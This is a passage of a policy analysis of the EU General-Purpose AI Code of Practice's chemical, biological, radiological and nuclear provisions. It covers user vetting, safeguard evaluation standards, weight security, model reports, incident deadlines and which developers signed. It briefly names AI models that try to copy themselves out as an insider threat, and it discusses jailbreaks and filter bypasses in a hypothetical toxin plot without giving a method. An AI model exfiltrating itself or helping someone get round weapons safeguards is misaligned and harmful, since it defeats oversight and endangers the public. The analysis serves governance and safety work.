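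Vetting can also make access harder for legitimate researchers. A four-person laboratory may not be able to name a head of insider security, as a large drug company easily can. Access can also depend on location. OpenAI limited GPT‑Rosalind to customers in the United States in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide only in September. In August, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was working with the US government on access to Mythos models for life scientists, so European researchers' access may depend partly on decisions in Washington. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that access depend on how risky a tool is and that developers balance security with fair access.

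Few tests cover the vetting itself. An evaluator could submit false applications to see whether reviewers catch them, record how long genuine applicants wait, and check whether approved users share their accounts. The last check matters because an attacker who steals a vetted biologist's login can avoid the strictest filters without jailbreaking the model.

### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

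Each company currently chooses its own tests, which makes the results hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes a remedy. It argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

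When Fable 5 was released, US officials feared that people could get around its safeguards, but they improvised their response and raised their concerns informally, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

GovAI makes seven recommendations. The table sets them beside the Code's current rules.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| 1. Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, and include how often safeguards block harmless requests | Signatories now choose their own benchmarks, and Appendix 3.3 does not mention harmless requests |
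| 2. Use a standard way to report how easily people can bypass safeguards and what the model can do afterwards | Appendix 3.3 requires tests under attack but sets no common measure |
| 3. Judge the safeguards for each major way of offering the model | Appendix 3.3 does not expressly require separate results for the public and vetted versions |
| 4. Specify how safeguards will get stronger as uplift grows within a risk tier | The Code links safeguards to tiers, so a model could improve a great deal before it triggers new ones |
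| 5. Report how new findings lead to a fresh assessment and better safeguards | Appendix 3.3 already covers future changes in effectiveness, but this would add detail |
| 6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable | Measure 5.1 lists vetted access only as an example |
| 7. Add other oversight when vetted users get fewer restrictions | The Code has no specific rule on this |

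The first two would probably make the most difference. Suppose two companies each report that their models refuse 95% of dangerous biology requests. That figure would not show that one model refuses nearly all requests about viruses but often answers those about toxins, or that the second model's safeguards fail after an hour of attack. A breakdown might reveal the first problem, and another test might reveal the second.

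*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar standard for how developers should report their tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. GovAI's proposal would extend this approach to safeguards, though only for biology.

The Commission might not have to rewrite the Code to put the proposal into effect. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques", and the AI Office could treat a widely accepted standard as evidence of what those are. According to SecureBio (2026), GovAI belongs to the group that won a contract to help the office monitor CBRN risks from AI.

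GovAI says its recommendations are not a complete guide to judging safeguards. Most current tests cover the model itself and its filters, but leave out access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore sketches a way to combine results from all of these into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a product's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. A single level would make products easy to compare but could hide a serious weakness. A company with an excellent filter and careless vetting might get the same level as one that does both moderately well, even though attackers would look for the careless vetting.

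### Protecting the weights

Most of these safeguards are useless if someone steals the model's weights. A thief can run the copy without the company's filters, ignore its vetting and try to train away the refusals. Commitment 6 therefore requires signatories to protect their models, and the buildings and computers that hold them, well enough to keep the risks from theft, leaks and unauthorised access acceptable.

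Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must take into account what the company's models can do now and what it expects them to be able to do later. It must cover at least two groups:

- **Non-state external threats.** The glossary describes an attack by a group about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. They spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.
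- **Insider threats.** These include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have got jobs at the company. The definition also covers accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

The goal must also include "other expected threat actors", which the Code does not define.

Appendix 4 lists the protections that signatories must use to meet the goal. They must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and check at least every six months who has access to them. They must run background checks and isolate models from other systems to protect against insiders. They must also have people try to break in, and employ a security team to respond to suspicious activity. A signatory can replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, and it can phase protections in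 as a model becomes more capable.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is downloadable. But the Code does not specify how to compare two models with different strengths. A company's model might be worse than a downloadable one at mathematics and programming but much better at virology, for example because the downloadable model's developer had filtered its training data. Recital (i) tells signatories to interpret the chapter by its purpose, so a company should not claim the exemption for a model that would give a thief more help with weapons than any downloadable one.

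When a company publishes a model's weights, Commitment 6 stops applying because anyone can already obtain them without stealing them. Measure 5.1 still applies, but user vetting and filters on the company's servers no longer protect against people who run their own copies. The company has to rely mainly on leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data and making that knowledge hard to restore.

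### Theft by states

The Code does not expressly require signatories to protect their models against states. A government can spend far more than EUR 1 million, work for years, and combine hackers outside the company with a recruit inside it. The Code describes outside hackers and insiders separately, so a company could prepare for each and still be vulnerable to the two working together.

The best argument for including states in a Security Goal is the phrase "other expected threat actors". In its August 2026 announcement about Fable 5, Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and said that access to the most advanced models could speed these up. A company that uses this threat to justify strict filters would find it hard to explain why its Security Goal left those states out.

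However, a company also has a reason to exclude the most capable intelligence services from its security goal. Measure 6.2 requires protections that meet the goal, so a signatory that promises to keep these services out may be unable to keep that commitment. The AI Office could object that a narrower goal does not match the model's capabilities, but the Code does not specify a capability level at which protection against states becomes necessary.

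It might be reasonable to base the level of security on who would benefit most from the stolen model. A state weapons programme already employs trained chemists and biologists, so it would gain little from a model that mainly corrects beginners' mistakes. Protection against criminal groups and insiders may be enough for such a model, although a state could steal the weights and leak them or pass them on. A model that helps expert teams design new weapons may also need protection against states, because they are among the few groups with the staff and laboratories to use it fully.

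## Monitoring after release and reports to the AI Office

The AI Office learns about a signatory's tests, limits and safeguards mainly from documents the signatory writes itself. Commitments 1, 7 and 9 of the Code (Samwald et al.) specify what these documents must contain and when the signatory must send them.

### The Framework and the people who answer for it

A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the Framework. The Office should therefore have the Framework about a week before release at the latest, and may have it months earlier because the duty to notify can start during training. The five days run from the final approval that the company's own rules require, so a company with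 a slow approval process can spend a long time on drafts that the Office never sees.

The Office gets the unredacted text, including details the company would leave out of a public version. Recital (d) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act to everything signatories send.

The signatory must review its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. The review must record each time the signatory departed from the Framework, and why. Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates, so an official who wants to know how often a signatory departed from its Framework may have to ask for the review.

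The Framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. Under Commitment 8, a board committee or independent body oversees the work, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This executive must not run research or products, so that the person checking the CBRN assessment has no stake in the launch. A fourth party, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the system works. Companies can divide the work differently, but the Code presumes that this arrangement is good enough. Companies must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that the company does not punish staff who report risks to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility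 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification, and includes a checklist for companies.

### The Model Report at release

The signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report can arrive on the day of release, so the Office has no guaranteed time to read it first. The Code also does not require the Office's approval for release.

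A signatory can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and a description of developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a more efficient training technique (Measure 7.5). The interim report need not include the full test results, so until the full report arrives, the Office might have only the signatory's argument that the CBRN risk is acceptable. This matters most if the signatory has published the model's weights, because the full report could then reveal a problem that nobody can fix.

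#### What the CBRN part must contain

Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, including the size of the safety margins. The signatory must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail and explain how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

Provider A, the hypothetical company from the earlier example, would report the results of its novice trial, explain why it treats Tier 1 as reached, and state that it relies on filters to keep the risk acceptable. This reasoning would fail if, for example, someone published a reliable way around the filters. Provider A must write down this condition before release, which makes it harder to dismiss such an event later as unimportant.

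Under Measure 7.3, the report must supply the evidence:

- the results of the risk modelling, and an estimate of the probability and severity of harm;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with the methods, the scoring and any comparison with people;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
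- the access, time and other resources that the company's own testers and the outside evaluators had;
- the safeguards, with their limitations, and the Security Goal with the measures that meet it.

The report must also outline how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months. Measure 7.4 requires it to include any available reports from outside evaluators, who control the publication of their findings. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the signatory must show which exception applied.

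The random samples let officials check whether a score means what the company claims. If a company reports that its model refused 95% of dangerous questions, the samples might show that some of those "refusals" contained useful hints. But if 5% of the answers in a test gave dangerous help, five random samples would include at least one of them only about 23% of the time, and the Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number", and probably should do so routinely for CBRN tests. The signatory must also provide any record of the model's work that materially affected the signatory's view of the risk, even if it was not in the random sample.

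### Redactions for national security

Measure 7.7 allows a signatory to redact its Model Report only where national security laws that apply to the signatory require redaction, so a signatory cannot redact the report just to protect trade secrets. Measure 1.4 has no such exception for the Framework, presumably because a general description of a company's methods should not need to include state secrets.

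The exception matters more for CBRN than for the other three specified risks, and most of all for nuclear weapons. A developer might ask a government laboratory to test whether its model can solve problems in nuclear weapon design. The questions, the answers and perhaps even the score could be secret. American law restricts access to information about nuclear weapon design, and most leading developers are American, so the AI Office could receive reports in which the evidence most relevant to nuclear risk is redacted.

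The Code does not require the signatory to summarise what it has removed or to name the law that required the removal. But Measure 7.2 still requires the signatory to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable. If that justification rests entirely on redacted tests, the AI Office could reasonably object that the signatory has not given one. The signatory could answer with an unclassified proxy test, or with a statement the government laboratory has cleared for release. Either would be weaker evidence than the original result.

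Incident reports follow a different rule, Measure 9.2, which allows redactions needed to comply with "other Union law" but does not mention the national security laws of other countries. An American signatory whose incident involved classified American information could therefore face conflicting duties.

### When the report needs an update

The signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risk acceptable has been materially undermined. Examples in Measure 7.6 include new tools or further training that change what the model can do, serious incidents, near misses, and better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the signatory itself plans such a change, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market. Connecting a chatbot to protein-design software could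 require a new CBRN assessment, even though the underlying model stays the same.

For changes the company does not control, the update is due only within "a reasonable amount of time". The company must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it.

Signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip this if the model has not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. The six-month rule may seldom apply, because companies now replace their best models within months and each new model needs its own report. The rule stops covering a model once it is no longer among the company's most capable, though people may still be using it. The Office then depends on the company to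 notice when its earlier reasoning about that model no longer holds.

### Monitoring a model in use

Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to keep gathering information about a model for as long as it is on the market, to find out whether the risk could have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The signatory can, for example, collect user feedback, pay people who find faults, watch public forums, analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, and record breaches of the usage rules. If the signatory runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too.

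For CBRN, a pattern of questions is often the most useful evidence. A single question about growing bacteria means little, but a month of questions about yield, storage and dispersal from one account could be a serious warning sign. A company that hosts a chatbot can look for such patterns. The developer of a downloadable model cannot see what people do with their own copies, so it has to rely on forums, research and police reports, which usually reveal misuse late.

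#### Access for outside evaluators

After release, Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to the model. This requirement is separate from the external testing before release under Appendix 3.5. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market for the risk in question, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Where available, they also get the models' chains-of-thought (the written reasoning steps before an answer). The requirement does not apply to a model that is similarly safe or safer for the same risk.

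Giving evaluators a version of the model that answers questions about pathogens freely is dangerous, because a careless evaluator could leak access to it. The Code therefore allows different selection criteria and security measures for each kind of access. The company could bring evaluators to its own premises or provide the hardware. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators.

The company may not train its models on evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly. It can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary". The Code's example is a finding whose disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. A method for getting weapons advice out of a model could easily qualify. The Code sets no maximum delay for such cases, so a company could hold back an embarrassing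 finding for much longer. The rule concerns publication, so it presumably does not stop an evaluator from telling the AI Office in confidence.

The vague words "adequate" and "appropriate" may matter more than these protections. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous. They point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. A company that gave two biologists a week with its model could argue that it had complied, and an evaluator could cite no figure in the Code to contradict it.

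### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 turns this into deadlines that depend on the type of harm. They run in calendar days from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report | Possible CBRN case |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Radioactive contamination closes a waterworks for good |
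| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Thieves copy a model that is strong in virology |
| Death | 10 days | A victim dies from a toxin that someone made with the model's help |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | A student is badly injured after following the model's wrong advice on handling a chemical |

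The signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even indirectly. It does not need proof. The signatory may report late only in "exceptional circumstances".

These periods are long for a contagious disease. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about tenfold in the ten days allowed for reporting a death. The periods are outer limits, though, and the Act still requires companies to report without undue delay. A company that knew on the first day that its model had helped start an outbreak could hardly justify waiting until the tenth.

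The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of resolution. The final report must add any related patterns found through monitoring and an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

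The European Commission published a form for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal says one would expect the form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The firm also compares the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing with how EU privacy law treats data breaches.

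The Commission has given less guidance on what counts as a serious incident. Its September 2025 draft covers only high-risk AI systems, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* confirms that the draft does not address the separate duty in Article 55.

### A foiled attack: incident or near miss?

Suppose a man with a biology degree plans to poison guests at a hotel. He learns on a forum how to get around Provider A's filters, and for three weeks the model helps him work out why his attempts to make a toxin keep failing. A supplier becomes suspicious of an order and calls the police, who arrest him before he has a usable dose and before anyone is harmed. Provider A reads about the arrest in a newspaper, searches its logs and finds the conversations.

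None of the four deadlines clearly applies. Nobody has died or fallen ill, and the man has not damaged property, the environment or infrastructure. He got past a safeguard, but he used his own account and stole nothing. Provider A could treat this as a serious cybersecurity breach out of caution, but the Code's examples, theft of weights and cyberattacks, suggest that the category is meant for more serious incidents. The attempt also did not obviously breach an EU rule that protects fundamental rights.

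The case fits the glossary's definition of a near miss because a serious incident was possible but did not happen. The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss. Data on near misses belong in a serious incident report only if the near misses seem connected to that incident.

Provider A must still reassess the CBRN risk and update its Model Report under Measure 7.6, because it listed a reliable way around the filters in that report as a condition under which its reasoning would fail, and that condition has now occurred. If it finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict or withdraw the model, or strengthen the filters, before proceeding. It may also have to review its Framework. The AI Office would learn of the plot through the updated Model Report, but perhaps only after several weeks, because the update has no fixed deadline.

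Small changes to the facts would change the result:

- If the man had made himself seriously ill, Provider A would have 15 days to report. The Code does not require the victim to be innocent.
- If a hotel guest had died, it would have 10 days.
- If he had broken into Provider A's systems and used a version without filters, the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would probably apply.
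- If the model had refused every request and he had relied on a textbook, there would be no incident involving the model, and probably no near miss either.

The deadlines therefore depend on how much harm occurred, which can be a matter of luck. The supplier's phone call did not improve the filters, but it removed the fixed deadline. Tying deadlines to harm is a sensible way to limit paperwork for most products, but it suits CBRN risk badly because the AI Office most needs to hear about the worst incidents before they cause harm.

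Requiring a report on every attempt would also be a mistake. Companies with hundreds of millions of users presumably block many suspicious requests, and reports about clumsy questions would make the serious cases hard to find. A narrower rule could cover cases like the hotel plot, where the model gave substantial help with a weapon and only something outside the company's control prevented the harm. Until the Code has such a rule, a signatory can report voluntarily.

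Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (September 2026) reports that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require reporting, and that OpenAI had formally reported one security incident to the AI Office but not others. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered the incident OpenAI reported but may not cover future incidents.

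### What the public gets to see

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signatories do not have to publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model, or a Framework summary if all their models are in that category.

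It makes sense to remove some CBRN details from a published summary. Naming the pathogens a model helps with most, or the questions its filter misses, would be useful to an attacker. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that OpenAI trains its models to give the public general insights on sensitive biology rather than step-by-step instructions, but that the company withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards. A company could still publish how many people took part in a trial, how well they did and how large its safety margin was, because an outside biologist could learn a lot from those numbers and an attacker very little.

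Signatories differ widely in what they publish. Anthropic's system cards, which describe individual models, give test scores, experts' ratings and some weaknesses in its evidence. They go well beyond the "high-level descriptions" that Measure 10.2 requires. *AI and biological risk*, a forum post on forecasting, calls the evaluations in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards the most thorough published so far, citing those for Claude 4 and GPT-5.

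OpenAI also publishes a summary of its Framework. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reports that the company outlined in July how its safety work fits the Code. In November, OpenAI added *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its safeguards from training to release, with a section on how it responds to and discloses incidents.

Mistral has no known public Framework. This does not prove that it has broken the Code, because it may have concluded that publication was unnecessary or that all its models qualify for the exception. Outsiders cannot check either conclusion without the documents.

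Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that missing documents are only part of the problem. Companies decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she writes that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism applies more to what the public can see than to what the AI Office can. Signatories must explain to the Office how they decided to proceed, and under Measure 10.1 they must be able to show it their key decisions and the reasons for their methods if it asks. But the Office has to know which choices to ask about, and a taxonomy could help.

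### GovAI's proposals for biological risk

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, identifies three obstacles to oversight. Companies use different methods, baselines and report formats, so officials cannot easily compare their results. Most evaluations cover the ordinary public version of a model, and companies evaluate other settings, such as trusted access programmes, less consistently. Outsiders know little about how companies monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk before and after release.

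GovAI makes nine recommendations to address these problems and prioritises five. It says some of the nine depend on further action by the AI Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code, while the rest describe how companies can meet the Code's existing general requirements. The table compares the five priorities with the Code's current text and includes a judgement of what each would need.

| GovAI's priority | What the Code already requires | What it would probably need |
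|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access | An assessment that covers all relevant versions, and a description of how their risks differ (Measure 7.1) | Companies can start now; guidance could set a minimum |
| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk | Monitoring and incident deadlines, but no deadline for near misses | Companies can set up the processes now; a binding near-miss deadline needs a revised Code |
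| Report how well safeguards work and withstand misuse | A description of safeguards and their limitations (Measure 7.3) | Guidance on which results to include |
| Link capability thresholds to named responses | A high-level description of the safeguards for each tier (Measure 1.1) | Companies can do this now; requiring more detail probably needs a revised Code |
| Report biological uplift in a standard format | An estimate in any adequate format (Measure 3.4) | A template for voluntary use; a revised Code to make it compulsory |

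The near-miss deadline would do the most to close the gap in the hotel example. The Office could encourage early reports through guidance, but guidance could hardly add a deadline that Measure 9.3 does not contain.

Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with new weapons, but added protections anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this as a sign that high thresholds alone are poor triggers for action. It suggests earlier warning levels based on data a company can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much they have to correct the model. If each level were linked to a named response, protections would follow from a rule made in advance and depend less on the company's caution at the time.

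A standard format for reporting uplift could be the easiest reform to start, because signatories could adopt it without waiting for a new Code. They would first have to agree on a baseline, because Provider A's 17% success rate is hard to compare with another company's 30% if one trial gave novices two weeks of practice and the other gave them two months.

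## Which developers signed, partly signed or declined

The Code's CBRN commitments apply only to companies that have signed its Safety and Security chapter. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code and noted separately that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The table groups all 22 companies by whether they have a model in the systemic-risk class, because the chapter's commitments normally don't apply to companies without one.

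| Model in the systemic-risk class? | Companies |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI (one chapter only) |
| Probably | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI |
| Probably not | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

The Commission's list does not show which signatories have such a model, so most of this sorting is a judgement based on the companies' known products. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most certain entries, because the chapter's chairs gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Amazon and Microsoft are harder to place because they train their own models but also sell access to other companies' models, and hosting a model does not make a company its provider. Microsoft's signature therefore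 does not cover the OpenAI models it offers to customers.

The CBRN duties probably do not yet apply to the 15 companies in the last row, but they would begin for any of them that trained a large enough model. The European Commission says a company that neither has nor plans a model in the class can still sign the chapter, but should then specify which of its ordinary models it will apply the measures to. The list does not show whether any of the 15 has done so.

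### Why the list is shorter than in 2025

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's page listed 28 names by April 2026, not counting xAI, and 21 by 1 August 2026. Between those dates, AI Studio Delta was added and eight names were dropped: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

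The Commission has not explained on its page why these eight disappeared. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and some may have decided that signing was no longer worthwhile in the months before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules. The Commission may also have removed organisations that do not develop general-purpose models. The change hardly matters for CBRN risk, because none of the eight is known for training large models.

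### xAI's partial signature

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, announced in July 2025 that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It argued that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. TechInformed quotes its word for this, "overreach".

xAI refused to sign the chapters on documentation and copyright, and none of the objections were about weapons risk. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing only for the duties in that chapter, so the AI Office should expect the same CBRN assessment from xAI as from OpenAI.

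SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, apparently without affecting xAI's commitment. xAI published a new version of its risk framework in June, and the Commission still listed xAI under its own name in September. Whoever signs the Code must have the authority to bind the provider, so if SpaceX moved Grok to a different legal entity, the AI Office would presumably want that entity to sign as well.

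### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign any part of the Code. He wrote that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI, and that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He predicted that it would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. He also noted that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the rules.

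According to TechInformed, EU sources replied that companies could decline to sign but would then have to show in other ways that they met their obligations.

Kaplan's claim that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis in the text. Article 55 does not mention independent external evaluators, a ten-day deadline for reporting a death, or a board committee that oversees risk. But codes of practice are meant to supply this kind of detail under the Act, and the Code does not bind companies that haven't signed it. His point about uncertainty is weaker, at least for CBRN, because a company that relies only on Article 55 has more to guess. The Code leaves important words such as "significantly" undefined, but Article 55 does not name CBRN risk at all.

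Meta had still not signed the code by September 2026. That summer it accepted a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase's *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026), but that code does not cover weapons.

In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model. Meta says the model matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, and plans to use it in the paid version of its Muse agent (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). On 30 November the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it the agent was coming to the EU (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, Cyprus News Agency). Meta announced the EU launch a week later (*Meet Muse*, 2026). If the European version runs on Muse Wonder or a similar model, Meta almost certainly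 has to give the AI Office a full account of that model's systemic risks.

Meta has not said whether it will publish Muse Wonder's weights. Doing so would not reduce its CBRN obligations. The Act exempts open-source models from part of Article 53, but not if they carry systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explains about an earlier Muse model in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Publishing the weights would make Article 55 harder to satisfy, because Meta could no longer filter what people asked the model.

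### Chinese developers

No large Chinese developer has signed. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that have not, and none of them was on the Commission's list in September 2026. They do not seem to have publicly explained why, so it is unclear whether they object to the Code, as Meta does, or see little to gain from it.

Article 55 applies to Chinese developers on the same terms as to anyone else if they offer a model with systemic risk on the EU market. It can be hard to tell whether a particular Chinese model is in this class. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission could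 still designate such a model because of its capabilities. Newer models may be well above that threshold.

These companies matter for CBRN risk because several of them publish their models' weights, so Europeans can run the models without the developers' filters. If the developer has never tested whether the model helps with pathogens, the AI Office has no Model Report and must start by requesting information from a company outside Europe.

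### What signing changes in law

Signing does not decide whether a company has to deal with CBRN risk. It changes how the company proves that it has done so.

A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep their commitments, and will trust them more because they are open about their methods. It also promised that a signatory would not automatically count as having broken the Code if some measures, such as cybersecurity protections, were not in place immediately after signing.

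A company that has not signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Throughout the model's life, the company may also receive more requests for information and for access to test the model. The Commission says this is because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

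The gap analysis gives the Code some influence over companies that rejected it. For example, Measure 9.3 does not bind a non-signatory that has no fixed deadline for reporting a death linked to its model. But the company would have to explain why its practice still counts as reporting "without undue delay", and the official reading the explanation would have the Code's ten-day deadline in mind. The company can argue that its own approach is better. The Code accepts in recital (f) that other methods may achieve equal or superior safety more efficiently, and says that these deserve wider use.

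Non-signatories have more room to argue about which risks count as systemic, because Appendix 1.4 does not bind them. Meta or Alibaba could claim that its model poses no systemic radiological risk, and the AI Office would have to base its answer on the Act's definition of systemic risk and recital 110.

Signatories are free to withdraw, and a new version of the Code does not automatically bind them. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, and the Commission will then invite signatories to sign the update. If the AI Office added a deadline for reporting near misses, as GovAI's proposals might require, a company that objected could decline to sign the new version.

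When the first list came out, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign face extra paperwork, which puts pressure on them to sign. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but that is too strong, since Meta refused and later launched products in Europe.

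### Meta's framework compared with the Code

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* suggests what "other means" of compliance might look like. The current version, dated 7 April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework is public, but Meta may also give the AI Office further documents in confidence.

Parts of Meta's framework follow the Code closely. Meta promises to review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence "has been materially undermined". Measure 1.3 of the Code has almost the same wording, so Meta's lawyers had evidently read the Code, although the company refused to sign it.

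| Point | The Code | Meta's framework | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Attacks and accidents in all four CBRN domains (Appendix 1.4) | Chemical and biological weapons | Partial |
| Models covered | Systemic-risk class, presumed above 10^25 operations | Models likely to break new ground in a risk area, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Partial |
| Elicitation | Draw out full ability (Appendix 3.2) | Versions that do not refuse, tools, and extra training if Meta may publish the weights | Good |
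| Outside testing | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5) | External experts "where appropriate" | Weak |
| Risk tiers | Measurable and based on capabilities (Measure 4.1) | Three levels, with no figure for chemical or biological ability | Partial |
| Safety margin | Must allow for three kinds of uncertainty (Measure 4.1) | Tests aim at an upper bound, with no separate margin | Partial |
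| Decision to release | Only if risk is acceptable (Measure 4.2) | Only if safeguards bring risk down to "moderate or lower" | Good |
| Forecast of the next tier | Required (Measure 1.1) | None published | Missing |
| Security | A goal that specifies the attackers (Measure 6.1) | Protection from "internal and external threat actors" | Partial |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days (Measure 9.3) | Critical incidents "as appropriate" | Weak |

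#### Threats and baselines

Meta's list of biological and chemical threats is better than those of some signatories. It has three parts: small groups with low or moderate skill that make known weapons of medium impact, skilled and well-funded groups that make weapons as harmful as the worst known agents, and skilled groups that develop new biological weapons. The list covers both parts of the Code's definition, lower barriers and greater impact. Google DeepMind, a signatory, has no separate threshold for the last two threats. Meta says it considers both states and private groups.

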